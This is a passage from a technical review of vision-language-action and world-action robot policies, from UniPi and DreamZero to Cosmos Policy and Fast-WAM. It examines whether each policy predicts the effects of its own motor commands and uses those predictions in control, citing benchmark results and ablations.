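The *GR-3 Technical Report* (Cheang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that is much closer to π0 than to GR-2. GR-3 is trained to generate action chunks by flow matching and to predict text from images and text. Neither loss involves a future image, and GR-3 receives only the current observation. ByteDance's researchers mention the video pretraining of GR-1 and GR-2 as earlier work but give no explicit reason for dropping it. They compare GR-3 with π0 but not with a version that predicts frames, so the change doesn't show that predicting frames had stopped being useful.

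GR-3 still learns from videos of people, but these come with hand trajectories, recorded by virtual-reality headsets the people wore. With up to ten recordings for each of 45 objects absent from the robot data, success at putting these objects in a container rose from 57.8% to 86.7%. The recordings supply the actions that Ego4D lacks, but GR-3 only learns to imitate them and isn't trained to predict their effects.

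The review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) groups GR-3 with GR-1 and GR-2 under "implicit world models", which it defines as policies that output both actions and predictions of future observations. GR-3 doesn't fit this definition. Other models on the list, including FLARE, UVA and WorldVLA, kept future prediction.

### Predicting features instead of pixels

Much of an image, such as a tablecloth's texture, is irrelevant to control, so some recent policies avoid predicting it. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) extends π0.5 with a network that predicts the future output of V-JEPA 2, a video encoder trained to predict features instead of pixels. A vision-language model first interprets the scene. The added network then predicts future features from this interpretation and recent images, and a third network generates an action chunk from all of these.

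Unlike in GR-1, the action network can use the prediction at run time. Hiding the predicted features from the trained policy reduced its success rate on LIBERO from 97.40% to 93.05%, but a version trained to act without them reached 96.85%. Most of the drop therefore probably came from removing an input the network had learned to rely on, rather than from losing information it needed.

The predictions were more useful on LIBERO-Plus, a version of the benchmark that alters seven factors, such as camera position and the robot's starting pose. The full policy succeeded 72.7% of the time, compared with 69.8% for a version whose action network did not receive the predictions and 67.6% for one trained without the prediction loss.

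PLaW-VLA predicts before it chooses an action, so the prediction can't depend on that action. It differs from GR-1 on the fourth question but not the second. It predicts how the task is likely to continue and then finds actions to match, so it too resembles an inverse model with a desired future as input. *PLaW-VLA* acknowledges a practical drawback of this design. When the arm strays from its path, the predictions can get worse, which can then lead to worse actions.

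The policy in *PredVLA* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) feeds its previous action, as an efference copy, into the part that predicts vision. It has only 0.68 million trainable parameters and predicts both visual features and the robot's joint angles and gripper state. The policy compares its predictions over the last 40 steps with the actual sensor readings, adjusts its internal state to reduce the error, and then outputs the next action. Sensor readings affect its recurrent network only through this adjustment.

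This is close to what the strict reading of AE-2 requires, since the prediction can vary with the action and its errors affect control. But the measured benefits are fairly modest. Removing the efference copy lowered success by 3 to 12 percentage points on three LIBERO suites. Turning off the correction from prediction errors lowered average success from 86.1% to 77.3%. Without that correction, no sensor reading can influence the robot, so the policy was effectively blind, yet it still completed about three-quarters of the tasks. LIBERO's scenes apparently vary so little that a robot can often succeed by replaying a learned movement.

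An efference copy also doesn't guarantee that the prediction uses the action correctly. The same top-level state drives both the actions and the visual predictions, so the network could learn to predict mainly from that state rather than the action. Only a test that changes the action could rule this out.

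## UniPi, which generates a video and then infers the actions

*Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UniPi almost a year before GR-1 appeared. UniPi predicts before choosing actions, as PLaW-VLA does, but uses a separate stage for each. One network receives the current camera image and a text instruction, and generates a video of a robot doing the task. A second, much smaller network infers the commands that would produce those frames.

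For an instruction ℓ, a starting image o₀ and H generated frames, the design amounts to

p(o₁…o_H, a₀…a_{H−1} | o₀, ℓ) = p(o₁…o_H | o₀, ℓ) × Πₜ p(aₜ | oₜ, oₜ₊₁).

The first factor is the video model, and the second is an inverse model applied to each pair of consecutive frames. The equation holds only if two neighbouring frames contain all the information relevant to the command between them. This is roughly true for reaching but not for gripping, because a gripper can look the same whether it squeezes an egg gently or hard.

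### One task from start to finish

In one set of simulated tasks, a robot arm works with white blocks and bowls of paint, and the instruction might call for a red block to the right of a cyan one. The arm has to pick up a white block, put it in the red bowl to colour it, and then set it down in the required position.

UniPi's video model generates this whole sequence before the arm moves. It first produces a few widely spaced frames, then fills in the frames between them. It receives the real starting image alongside every frame it generates, because otherwise the generated scene can drift from the actual one.

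The inverse model then converts the frames into commands. In practice, it is a small network that takes an image and outputs seven numbers, six for the joints and one for contact. Du and colleagues trained it on 20,000 videos with recorded actions. Much of what it does seems to be estimating the arm's posture from the image. The robot then carries out the commands open-loop. UniPi could generate a new video after every action, but this would have been very slow, and Du and colleagues didn't do it in any of their experiments.

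On instructions that combined familiar elements in new ways, UniPi succeeded in about 60% of placing tasks and 46% of tasks involving spatial relations. The best comparison methods managed about 13% and 10%. Those methods were weak by later standards, though, and UniPi did much worse on CALVIN. *Video Prediction Policy* (Hu, Guo et al., 2024) reports that UniPi completed an average of 0.92 tasks out of five on the unseen desk, compared with 3.06 for GR-1. UniPi completed the first task 56% of the time and all five only 4% of the time. Hu and colleagues criticise it for generating finished video, which takes so long that the robot has to act without feedback.

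### Where the robot's body comes in

Du and colleagues call the video model "environment and agent agnostic". Recordings of people and of many different robots can all help train it, and an engineer with a new robot arm can keep the video model and train only a new inverse model.

The video model never receives a command, which is a serious limitation for AE-2, so it treats the arm like any other moving object. UniPi would still generate a video of the arm reaching for the block if an experimenter disconnected the motors, or if the starting image came from somebody else's robot. The video model may contain a lot of information about the world, such as that a block rises with the gripper holding it. But it contains no model of the self in Hurley's sense, because nothing in it distinguishes the arm that the system controls from any other arm.

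Hou and colleagues define a world model broadly enough that the definition could still cover UniPi, as it could GR-1. But they also say that plausible futures are of limited value for closed-loop control if they don't match the robot's actions. In UniPi, only the inverse model connects the generated video to the robot's actions.

### Does an inverse model satisfy AE-2?

There is a good argument that it does. In the panning camera example, a forward model maps a 3-degree turn to a shift of −30 pixels, and an inverse model maps the shift back to the turn. Both contain the fact that the image moves 10 pixels per degree. AE-2 doesn't specify the direction of the mapping, and UniPi uses its inverse model to choose every command.

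UniPi's two parts even determine a forward model, at least for some actions. By Bayes' rule,

p(o'|o,a) = p(a|o,o') p(o'|o) / Σ p(a|o,o'') p(o''|o),

where the sum runs over every possible next image o''. Suppose a video model for the panning camera gives a 50% chance to a shift of −10 pixels, 30% to −20 and 20% to −30. To find out what a 3-degree turn would do, we multiply each chance by the inverse model's probability that a 3-degree turn caused that shift. This is 1 for the last shift and 0 for the others. The products are 0, 0 and 0.2, and dividing by their total gives a 100% chance of −30. For a 5-degree turn, however, every product is 0 and the formula gives no answer, because the video model never generates a shift of −50. The forward model that UniPi implies therefore covers only actions that fit the behaviour in its training videos.

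UniPi also never does this calculation. An observer could do it from outside, as in Richens and colleagues' theorem. That may be enough for the permissive reading but not for the strict one.

A stronger objection is that an inverse model can do only some of what Butlin and colleagues want the model for. For example, if someone knocks the camera 1 degree to the right, an inverse model that receives the real images before and after will infer a 1-degree turn. If the system has a record that it sent no command, it could then attribute the turn to something else.

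The moving cup is a harder case. When the robot turns its camera 3 degrees, the wall shifts by −30 pixels and the cup by −22. The inverse model infers a 3-degree turn from the wall's shift, which matches the command, and outputs nothing else. To work out that the cup's own movement contributed +8 pixels, the system needs a forward prediction of how far the turn would have shifted a stationary cup.

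An inverse model can also succeed while containing very little information about how the arm affects other things. Hu and colleagues say their inverse model only has to follow the robot's movement in the predicted future and can ignore new objects and backgrounds. It could therefore output the right commands for pushing a block without containing any information about how pushed blocks move.

AE-2's wording allows an inverse model, but most of the reasoning behind it requires a forward one. UniPi has know-how about its body, which is easier to identify than π0's because it is in a separate network. Unlike GR-1, UniPi also uses predicted images at run time. But it fails the strict reading because overriding its commands does not change the video, although editing the video changes the commands. Its inverse model also never receives the real images that might reveal a push.

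A more recent policy, *LaWAM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses both a forward and an inverse model. *LaWAM* trained an encoder to compare the visual features of an earlier and a later image and summarise the change in a short code, called a latent action. A decoder learned to predict the later features from the earlier ones and the code. Most previous projects of this type discarded the decoder after training, but LaWAM uses it to control the robot. The policy picks a code, the decoder predicts the resulting features, and a third network generates motor commands from the current and predicted features.

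The decoder is a forward model of the code, since a different code would lead to a different prediction. But the code is not the motor command, which LaWAM generates afterwards, so changing the command would not change the prediction. The codes also came partly from 1,500 hours of first-person video of people, so they can describe changes that no robot made. During training, Chen and colleagues did require the code to help predict where the robot's hand would end up, which ties it more closely to the robot's own movement than anything in UniPi's video model. LaWAM is therefore closer than UniPi to the strict reading, but it still doesn't predict the effects of its motor commands.

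### When the video shows something the robot cannot do

Because the video model doesn't represent the robot's limits separately, it can generate a movement that the arm can't make. Suppose an arm can reach 80 centimetres and the video shows it grasping a block 90 centimetres away. The inverse model can't output "impossible", so it will still convert the picture into seven numbers, probably ones for a fully stretched arm. The gripper then closes 10 centimetres short of the block. The following frames show the block rising, so the inverse model outputs the commands for lifting, and the arm rises with an empty gripper.

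UniPi's one safeguard against this is that its low-level controller stops attempting a command after two seconds, because some commands are physically infeasible. This keeps the robot from trying indefinitely to reach an impossible position, but it sends the video model no signal that the plan has failed. Du and colleagues describe no step that compares the camera's view with the generated frame, and they acknowledge that the video model sometimes hallucinates movements.

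The comparison would be easy to add, since UniPi's video already shows what the camera should see next. A large difference would show that something had gone wrong, and the system could generate a new video from the current image, but the cause would be hard to identify. The video might have shown something impossible, the inverse model might have chosen the wrong command, or someone might have moved the block. A forward model could help distinguish these cases by predicting what the chosen command should have done. If the arm went where the forward model predicted but not where the video showed it, the error was in the video or the inverse model. If the arm didn't go where the forward model predicted, a push or an error in the forward model was more likely.

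### Policies that read a video model's internal features

Like UniPi, Hu and colleagues' Video Prediction Policy runs a video model first and then infers the actions, but it doesn't generate a finished video. They started with Stable Video Diffusion, an open video generator with 1.5 billion parameters, and trained it further on about 194,000 recordings of people handling objects and 179,000 of robots. Such a generator normally removes noise from a clip over many steps. Their policy runs only the first step, takes features from several of the network's layers, and passes a compressed version of them to a second network that generates ten actions. The video model takes less than 160 milliseconds, and the policy updates seven to ten times a second.

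Like GR-1, the video model learned to minimise squared error, so its best output after one denoising step from pure noise is an average of the clips that could follow. Hu and colleagues found that one-step predictions lacked detail but still showed roughly how the arm and objects would move.

On CALVIN's unseen desk, the policy completed an average of 4.33 tasks. When they replaced the video model with other image encoders, the average fell to between 1.23 and 2.58. They take this as evidence that the predicted future helps the policy, and it may, but the encoders also differed in size and pretraining. A cleaner test would have kept the video model and hidden only its features for future frames. The policy also depends on familiar video. When they left CALVIN's own clips out of the video training, the average fell to 3.31, even though the second network still learned from the same recorded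 actions.

The more frequent updates reduce the problem of impossible videos but don't solve it. If the arm fails to reach a block, the next prediction starts from an image of the arm's actual position. The policy can then try again, but it has no record of the previous prediction to compare with that image.

In *Video Prediction Policy 2*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) observe that policies of this kind often predict the wrong movement in unfamiliar settings and then carry it out. They attribute this to developers mostly optimising video generators for attractive footage, and to training a generator to produce actions as well, which can damage what it learned from video. They therefore improve the video model first. They took a 14-billion-parameter generator and trained it on clips of complete subtasks, with captions that specify which hand moves, which object it moves and how.

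They then trained the model to generate an eight-second clip in a single step that takes about 0.12 seconds. This step learns to reproduce the full process's final output, unlike the first version's single step, so it can generate one definite approach to the cup instead of a blend. A separate network takes the video model's internal features as input and generates two seconds of actions in another 0.1 seconds.

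Guo and colleagues tested the video model after training it on complete subtasks but before adapting it to single-step generation. They gave it 50 pairs of robot images and instructions, and a language model judged whether each video followed the instruction. The video model succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 4% for the generator they started with. This tests passive prediction, because a video can pass by showing the right block in the right place even if the robot's arm could not make the movement.

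Better video went along with better control. On a real two-armed robot, without training for the specific tasks, Video Prediction Policy 2 succeeded 58.5% of the time, compared with 40.0% for π0.5 and 20.5% for Fast-WAM, a model that skips video generation at run time. On LIBERO-Pro, which moves the objects or changes the task, it succeeded 45.0% of the time, compared with 11.0% for π0.5, although both scored above 96% on the ordinary benchmark. Guo and colleagues infer that their policy follows instructions instead of replaying memorised trajectories. If they are right, a policy can become much less dependent on familiar trajectories without a forward model of its commands.

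In recordings from different robots, the command for the same leftward movement might be a positive number on one axis or a negative number on another. Guo and colleagues converted most of the recordings to a shared coordinate system, so that movements that look alike have similar numbers. Without this, the action network would have had to learn a different relation between image and command for each dataset.

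### Subgoal images in π0.7

π0.7 uses still images where UniPi used video. A separate 14-billion-parameter image generator receives the current camera views and the current subtask, and generates pictures of how the scene should look when the subtask is complete. It also receives labels for the speed and quality of the performance and for whether the robot makes a mistake. Ai and colleagues set these at run time to high quality and no mistakes, so the pictures show a goal rather than a neutral forecast. The generator doesn't receive the robot's commands. π0.7's action network does receive the commands that are already under way, but it can't pass them back to the generator.

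Ai and colleagues found that the policy trained much faster with subgoal images, because predicting actions becomes essentially an "inverse dynamics" problem when the network is given an image of where the arm will end up. They included the images in only a quarter of the training examples, so π0.7 also learned to act without them. At run time, subgoal images helped most clearly with unusual instructions, such as picking up something used to eat soup. There, the image generator identifies the object as a spoon, and the policy must still infer how to move the arm to match the picture.

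π0.7's training also included generated images, which makes it less sensitive to errors in the generator's output but doesn't train it to signal that it can't achieve a goal. The robot requests a new picture when the subtask changes or after four seconds, whichever comes first. If it drops a cup one second after receiving a picture of the cup on a shelf, it may keep that picture for another three seconds, though π0.7 can still respond to its cameras and reach for the cup again during that time. The new picture then replaces the old one without any check on whether the robot achieved what the old one showed.

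## Unified World Models and Cosmos Policy, which model video and actions together

UniPi and π0.7 generate images of the future in one network and infer commands in another, and the image-generating network never receives those commands. A newer group of policies does both in one network. These are world-action models (WAMs), robot policies that learn to predict future observations as well as actions.

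The network learns the joint distribution p(o',a|o), which is the probability of each combination of an action and a next observation, given the present one. There are two ways to split it:

p(o',a|o) = p(o'|o) p(a|o,o') = p(a|o) p(o'|o,a).

The first factorization follows UniPi's order, with passive prediction followed by an inverse model. The second starts with a policy and ends with a forward model. Hou and colleagues treat all four factors as related queries of one joint distribution. A network that has learned this distribution therefore has the information a forward model needs, at least for actions that occur in its data.

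### Conditioning and averaging

Suppose 100 recordings start from the same view of a cup. The operator grasps it slowly in some and quickly in others, and the cup sometimes slips.

| | Cup held | Cup slips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow grasp | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Fast grasp | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

The table is a small joint distribution. For a fast grasp, we look only at the second row, where the cup stays in the gripper in 10 of 20 cases, or 50%. The same calculation gives 90% for a slow grasp. Looking only at the row for one action is called conditioning on the action, and the resulting percentage is the forward model's prediction.

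If we ignore the action, we add up the rows and get 82%. This passive prediction averages over the action (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%), so it depends on how often the operators chose each grasp. A robot about to grasp fast would be much too optimistic if it relied on the 82%.

An inverse model uses the columns in the same way. The cup slips in 18 recordings, and 10 of those show a fast grasp, so the model would give a fast grasp a probability of 56%.

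### Noise levels as switches

*Unified World Models* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a network called UWM that can do all of these calculations with images and action chunks. UWM uses diffusion, a method related to flow matching that also starts from random noise and removes it in steps.

Each training example contains the current images, the actions that followed and the later images. The program adds noise to the actions and, separately, to the later images. It picks the two noise levels independently, each anywhere from 0 (clean) to T (nothing but noise). The network receives the noisy actions and images, both noise levels and the clean current images, and has to estimate the noise in each. The loss is

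L = E[w_a‖ε̂_a − ε_a‖² + w_o‖ε̂_o − ε_o‖²],

where ε_a and ε_o are the noise on the actions and on the later images, the hats mark the network's estimates, and w_a and w_o are weights that set the balance between the two.

Shuffling the training pairs did not change the behaviour-cloning loss, but separating later images from the actions that led to them would raise UWM's loss, because a noise-free action would no longer help the network remove noise from the image. UWM's training therefore rewards it for learning how actions affect later images.

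Since training covers every combination of noise levels, a user can choose what the network computes by setting them.

| Mode | Action | Later image |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, p(a\|o) | network removes the noise | stays at T |
| Passive prediction, p(o'\|o) | stays at T | network removes the noise |
| Forward model, p(o'\|o,a) | clean, supplied by the user | network removes the noise |
| Inverse model, p(a\|o,o') | network removes the noise | clean, supplied by the user |

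Pure noise contains no information about which grasp the operator chose, so holding the action at T averages over the rows of the table, while a clean action selects one row. If UWM had learned the cup example perfectly, half of its samples would show a held cup given a fast grasp, and 82% would with the action at T. Each sample would show a single outcome, whereas GR-1 would have blended the two.

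The same switch lets UWM learn from video without recorded actions. For these examples, Zhu and colleagues hold the action's diffusion timestep at T, so the model learns to predict future frames without being given the action.

### How well does the forward mode work?

Zhu and colleagues tested the forward mode by supplying recorded actions and looking at the resulting images, which closely resembled the camera recordings. But the demonstrators had chosen these actions, so a good passive predictor could often have done as well.

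Unified World Models tested the inverse mode more thoroughly. In two simulated tasks, UWM received the future images from a recorded demonstration and inferred the actions. Within the time the demonstration took, it succeeded in 65% of attempts at one task and 55% at the other, compared with 47% and 26% for the same network in policy mode. Given much more time, the policy succeeded in nearly all attempts, so the inverse mode's advantage was in keeping to the recorded path.

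The forward mode is also limited by its training data. A user can supply any action chunk, including one that would knock a cup off the table, but if no operator ever did that, the data don't determine what image should follow. UniPi's implied forward model gave no prediction in such cases, whereas UWM will generate an image that may be wrong.

The other weakness is that, as in π0's demonstrations, the operators were partly reacting to events. If they swerved when the cup slid away, UWM may predict that the cup will move whenever a user inputs a swerve.

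### Does an unused forward model count?

UWM can serve as a forward model, but it runs in policy mode when it controls a robot. The later image stays pure noise throughout, and the program never switches to forward mode to check what an action would lead to.

A forward mode that never runs doesn't satisfy the strict reading of AE-2. It doesn't clearly satisfy the permissive reading either, because O'Regan and Noë don't count mastery that is merely stored. UWM does have practical know-how about moving the arm, but so does π0, which has no forward mode.

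One reason to count the unused capacity is that the same weights produce both UWM's actions and its predictions, so whatever they have learned about the effects of actions may also improve the actions. Zhu and colleagues pretrained UWM on 2,000 robot recordings and then trained it further on each of five real tasks. In familiar conditions, it succeeded in an average of 76% of attempts, compared with 52% for a similar policy that learned only actions. When both learned the tasks without pretraining, they did about equally well. Adding 2,000 recordings without commands raised UWM's average to 83%. Zhu and colleagues attribute its success partly to a "causal understanding" of actions and images.

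The results show that predicting images helped, but not that the forward mode in particular was responsible. PAD, an earlier model that uses a single noise level for actions and images, averaged only 20%. It would be a good comparison if it didn't also process the current image differently, which Zhu and colleagues think explains most of its poor performance. As with GR-1, passive prediction could have produced the better weights.

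At the last step in policy mode, the network receives an almost clean action and a fully noised future, which are almost exactly the inputs a forward prediction starts from. The network also outputs a noise estimate for the image at every step, whether or not the program uses it. So part of the computation behind a forward prediction may well take place each time the robot chooses an action, though too late to change the action much.

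At earlier steps, a rough expectation of the outcome could still influence the action, but only a probe and an intervention could show whether it does. Until someone does that experiment, UWM in policy mode seems to have the capacity that AE-2 requires but not to use it.

### DreamZero generates the action and its future together

Other WAMs generate future video while they choose the action. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) present DreamZero, which they built at NVIDIA from a 14-billion-parameter video generator. DreamZero removes noise from 1.6 seconds of video and the matching actions at the same time. Ye and colleagues describe this as video prediction followed by an inverse model, with both parts in one network, and they call the video an implicit visual planner.

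DreamZero in its standard form uses the same noise level for video and actions, so it can't set them separately as UWM does. It never trains on a clean action with a noisy future, so there is no reason to expect it to predict the effects of an action supplied from outside. Each generated video fits the actions generated with it, but DreamZero doesn't predict what other actions would have led to. Ye and colleagues present this as an advantage, because a robot with an ordinary forward model has to search through possible actions before it can move, while DreamZero produces its actions directly and can update them about seven times a second.

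Their main evidence that the generated future matters for control is that the robot generally did what the video showed, even when the video was wrong. They trace most failures to the video rather than to the step from video to action. They observed this by watching the robot, and don't report how closely success followed a measure of video quality. As with GR-2, the match could also arise without the video guiding the actions.

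On simple pick-and-place tasks, the 14-billion-parameter version made 50% of the possible progress and a 5-billion-parameter version made 21%. Ye and colleagues say the smaller version more often generated things that weren't there, which led to wrong actions. VLAs of similar sizes, trained on the same data, made no progress. A larger network may be better at many things besides video, though, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicting the future more accurately.

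In another experiment, Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero on additional video without any commands, either 12 minutes of people doing nine unfamiliar tasks or 20 minutes of another robot doing them. DreamZero's average progress on these tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3% with the human video and to 55.4% with the robot video. Because the added video could train only video prediction, this is better evidence that improving the predicted future improves the actions. But the standard errors were between 8 and 10 percentage points, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

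DreamZero-Flash, a faster version of DreamZero, trains on actions at every noise level but keeps the video mostly noisy, so it learns to choose actions before the video is finished. With a single step of noise removal, it made 74% of the possible progress in clearing a table. The standard version made 52% with one step and 83% with four. A robot can therefore act fairly well on a very rough prediction of the future, and some later WAMs, such as Fast-WAM, skip generating video at run time.

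After the robot carries out a chunk of actions, DreamZero discards the frames it generated and puts the real ones in the network's memory, which prevents errors from building up over time. It never compares the generated frames with the real ones, so although the generated video may help it choose actions, it doesn't use that video to interpret what happens next. Its memory also contains past images but no past commands, so it has no direct record of which changes it tried to cause.

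Qian, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *WAM-RL*, do compare the predicted images with the real ones, but during training. They reward a WAM's action network when the robot's movements lead to images like the ones the video network predicted. The complete method raised success from 68% to 82% on one set of LIBERO tasks, and from 19% to 22% on a simulated plant-watering task. The prediction works as a target, since the error corrects the action. In the phantom-limb account, the error corrects the forward model instead. They describe the action network as a "translator" of the imagined future. The video network also learns during this training, but only from successful attempts.

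### Cosmos Policy can plan with its predictions

*Cosmos Policy* (2026), from NVIDIA and Stanford, uses the forward model more directly. It adapts a 2-billion-parameter video generator without changing its architecture. The generator works on a sequence of frames, so *Cosmos Policy* inserts extra frames for the robot's joint positions, its actions and a value, which estimates how likely the task is to succeed from the predicted future. Repeated copies of the relevant numbers fill each extra frame. The sequence runs from the present state to the action chunk, the state after the chunk, and the value of that state.

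In Cosmos Policy, half of each training batch trains the network to generate the action, future state and value from the present state. Another quarter provides the action as an input and trains the network to predict the future state and value. This quarter trains a forward model explicitly, whereas UWM learned one through its random noise levels. The last quarter also provides the future state and trains the network to estimate its value.

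Cosmos Policy can run in two modes. In direct mode, it generates the actions, future and value together, but the robot uses only the actions. It succeeded in 98.5% of attempts on LIBERO and 67.1% on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. Training without the extra targets lowered its average success by 1.5 percentage points. In this mode, predicting the future and value serves mainly as an auxiliary training loss, and the unused forward model raises the same issue as UWM's.

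In planning mode, the network proposes several action chunks. For each chunk, a second copy of the network predicts the resulting state three times and estimates the value of each predicted state five times, which gives 15 values. The program checks whether most of these values indicate success or failure and averages only the values in the majority. For example, if nine values are 0.9 and six are 0.1, the score is 0.9, while the average of all 15 would be 0.58. The robot then carries out the chunk with the highest score.

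The researchers found that demonstrations alone were not enough to train the second copy. In one task, a two-armed robot must pull a ziploc bag's slider to open it. The original network could fail to predict that the gripper would lose hold of the slider, probably because nearly all the demonstrations were successful. So they trained the second copy further on 648 recordings of policies attempting the tasks, including failures, and it then predicted lost grips more accurately.

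Planning raised the average score by 12.5 points on two difficult tasks, opening the bag and collecting scattered candies, from starting positions chosen to be hard. It also did better than a version that estimated the value of each action directly, without predicting the resulting state. The second comparison is more relevant to AE-2 because both versions compared actions, but only one did so by predicting what the robot would sense. The researchers suggest that predicting the state makes better use of limited data.

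In planning mode, Cosmos Policy does fairly well on three of the four questions. It predicts future images and joint positions, the predictions depend on the proposed action, and they affect what the robot does. But choosing one chunk of actions takes about five seconds, and the robot then moves for two seconds without new images. This is much closer to AlphaGo choosing a move, which Butlin and colleagues don't count as control, than to a person correcting a reach. Cosmos Policy also doesn't compare its chosen prediction with what the cameras later show, so planning mode gives it no way to separate its own effects from external changes.

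### Counterfactual planning

A counterfactual describes what would happen if something were different. For a forward model, that something is the robot's action. Park and colleagues, whose work on moving targets gave evidence that WAMs rely on familiar trajectories, also propose a method they call counterfactual planning, but it changes the scene rather than the action.

Their program first has the WAM generate a long sequence of actions to find when the gripper would close. A separate tracker estimates where the moving target will be then. The program edits the camera image to show the target there, with the arm back in its starting pose, and the WAM plans from this edited image. The program then joins the plan to the arm's actual position. In simulated two-handed grasping of a moving object, one WAM succeeded 83.3% of the time with this method and 10.0% with its ordinary procedure. On a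 real robot, the method succeeded in 76.7% of 30 attempts at grasping a moving piggy bank and placing it in a basin, compared with none when the robot only replanned from new images.

These gains are large, but they don't show that the WAM can predict what would happen if the robot acted differently. The program changes the target's location in the observation o and lets the WAM choose the action a. The separate tracker also accounts for the target's movement, so the method doesn't show that the WAM distinguishes this movement from changes the robot causes.

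Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compare alternative actions in *Beyond Visual Quality*. They saved the simulator's state at 48 moments in four RoboCasa tasks and sampled 16 action chunks from Cosmos Policy at each. They executed the first half of every chunk from the same saved state, then let the usual policy finish the task. Choosing among the 16 chunks at random led to success 68.9% of the time. Always choosing the best chunk, with every outcome known in advance, would have led to success 79.2% of the time.

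Those figures imply that the choice of chunk rarely mattered. All 16 chunks led to success at 32 of the moments, and all 16 failed at another 10. At the remaining six, about three of the 16 succeeded on average. A planner could therefore improve the result only at those six moments, by picking one of the few chunks that would succeed.

In a separate test on 24 tasks, Yuan and colleagues had the robot choose among four candidate actions at each decision, using the value that Cosmos Policy generates with each action. The robot succeeded 66.8% of the time, compared with 65.9% when it didn't choose among candidates. When they resampled the tasks to measure the uncertainty, the difference ranged from a loss of about 1.5 points to a gain of about 3.2, so the test doesn't establish an improvement. Choosing by the sharpness of the predicted image, or by a vision-language model's evaluation of it,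 did no better.

This doesn't contradict the 12.5-point gain, because Yuan and colleagues studied different tasks and used the value that came with the model rather than a copy refined on hundreds of its own attempts. They can't yet tell whether the predicted images lacked the important differences or the scores didn't reflect them.

The cup example suggests another possible reason. Samples from a joint distribution come as pairs of an action and a future, and a good future may be due to luck rather than the action. Suppose a program samples many pairs and picks at random among those that show a held cup. Of 82 such pairs, 72 have a slow grasp and 10 a fast one, so the robot grasps slowly 88% of the time and holds the cup in about 85% of attempts, only slightly more than the 82% it would get without this selection. If the program instead worked out the average outcome of each action, the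 robot would always grasp slowly and would hold the cup 90% of the time. Cosmos Policy's planning mode is closer to the second procedure because it makes several predictions for each action, as planners with a separate world model can also do.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *AD-WM* that a model that takes the action as an input can predict recorded transitions accurately and still distinguish poorly between candidate actions from the same state. Most of an image stays the same whichever way the gripper moves, so a model can have a low average error while getting the few important differences wrong. To address this, they train the model so that another network can recover the action from the predicted change.

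More varied data may also help. *MA-WAM* (2026) tested a planner in multi-agent simulations by restoring the simulator and carrying out each of the planner's eight candidate actions. The model ranked pairs of candidates correctly 58% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *pico-WAM* (2026) trained a small WAM on simulated outcomes of actions the demonstrator didn't take, and its ranking of candidates improved. With the same policy proposing actions, the robot did substantially better when the simulator's exact costs replaced the model's own scores. In that system, at least, the policy was already proposing better actions than the forward model could identify.

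## Fast-WAM, Simple-WAM and whether prediction is needed at run time

World-action models are slow because the robot waits while they generate video. In 2026 several groups tested whether the robot could act without generating video after training. Their results matter for AE-2, which requires a system to use its model in perception or control. If a robot acts just as well without generating video, the prediction was only a training aid, as it was in GR-1.

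### Fast-WAM learns from video and then stops generating it

*Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines a 5-billion-parameter video generator with a 1-billion-parameter action network. It takes the current camera image and an instruction and generates 32 actions. During training it also learns to predict video of the period those actions cover.

An attention mask limits which parts of the network can use information from which others. The positions that hold future frames can use the current image and one another. The positions that hold actions can do the same, but neither group can use the other. The current image's positions can use neither group. Deleting the future frames after training therefore leaves the actions unchanged, and the robot runs the video network only once per chunk, on the current image. As in GR-1, the predicted video cannot depend on the action or influence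 it.

The researchers compared Fast-WAM with three variants. Fast-WAM-Joint generates video and actions together. Fast-WAM-IDM generates the video first and then infers the actions from it, as UniPi does. The third is trained without a video objective. They tested all four models on LIBERO and on RoboTwin, a set of 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots.

| Success rate (%) | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
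|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM (no video at run time) | 91.8 | 97.6 |
| Fast-WAM-Joint | 90.6 | 98.5 |
| Fast-WAM-IDM | 91.3 | 98.0 |
| No video training | 83.8 | 93.5 |

Generating video at run time made little difference to performance, but removing the video objective from training lowered the RoboTwin score by 8 points. On a real towel-folding task, the version trained without that objective succeeded only 10% of the time. Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds per chunk, compared with 810 for the IDM variant. Yuan and colleagues conclude that video prediction may help mainly by improving what the network learns in training.

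The 8 points measure the benefit of continuing to predict video while learning from robot demonstrations. They exclude any benefit from the earlier video pretraining, because even the last variant started from the pretrained video generator.

The near tie on RoboTwin also hides large differences on some tasks. Fast-WAM-Joint opened a microwave in 3% and 14% of attempts under the two test conditions, compared with 62% and 45% for Fast-WAM. Both variants that generate video also did far worse than Fast-WAM at pressing a stapler and at putting a can in a basket. On the other 47 tasks, each averages about a point higher than Fast-WAM, so the overall averages are close partly because gains and losses cancel out. This isn't evidence that generating video helps, because dropping tasks after seeing the results biases the comparison against Fast-WAM.

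### The same comparison in unfamiliar conditions

LIBERO tests a policy on scenes very similar to those in its demonstrations. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) therefore repeats the comparison in less familiar conditions. It keeps Fast-WAM's networks, data and training budget, and changes only whether the action network can use the future frames.

| Success rate (%) | Uses future frames | Doesn't use them |
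|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 97.75 | 96.85 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 67.72 | 53.75 |
| LIBERO, 10 demonstrations per task | 96.95 | 88.50 |
| Held-out tasks, no data | 6.25 | 2.10 |
| Held-out tasks, video only | 69.90 | 5.90 |

The first row agrees with *Fast-WAM*, but the policy without future frames does worse in every other row. For the last two rows, the researchers left each of LIBERO's four task suites out of the action training in turn and tested on the missing suite. In the last row, the video network also trained on recordings of the missing tasks, but without the commands.

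The 64-point gap in that row arises because the policy that uses future frames has learned to turn predicted frames into movements, as an inverse model would. Once its video network can predict a new task, its action network can often carry it out. In the other policy, the new recordings can affect the actions only by changing how the network represents the current image, and the action network has not been trained on the new tasks.

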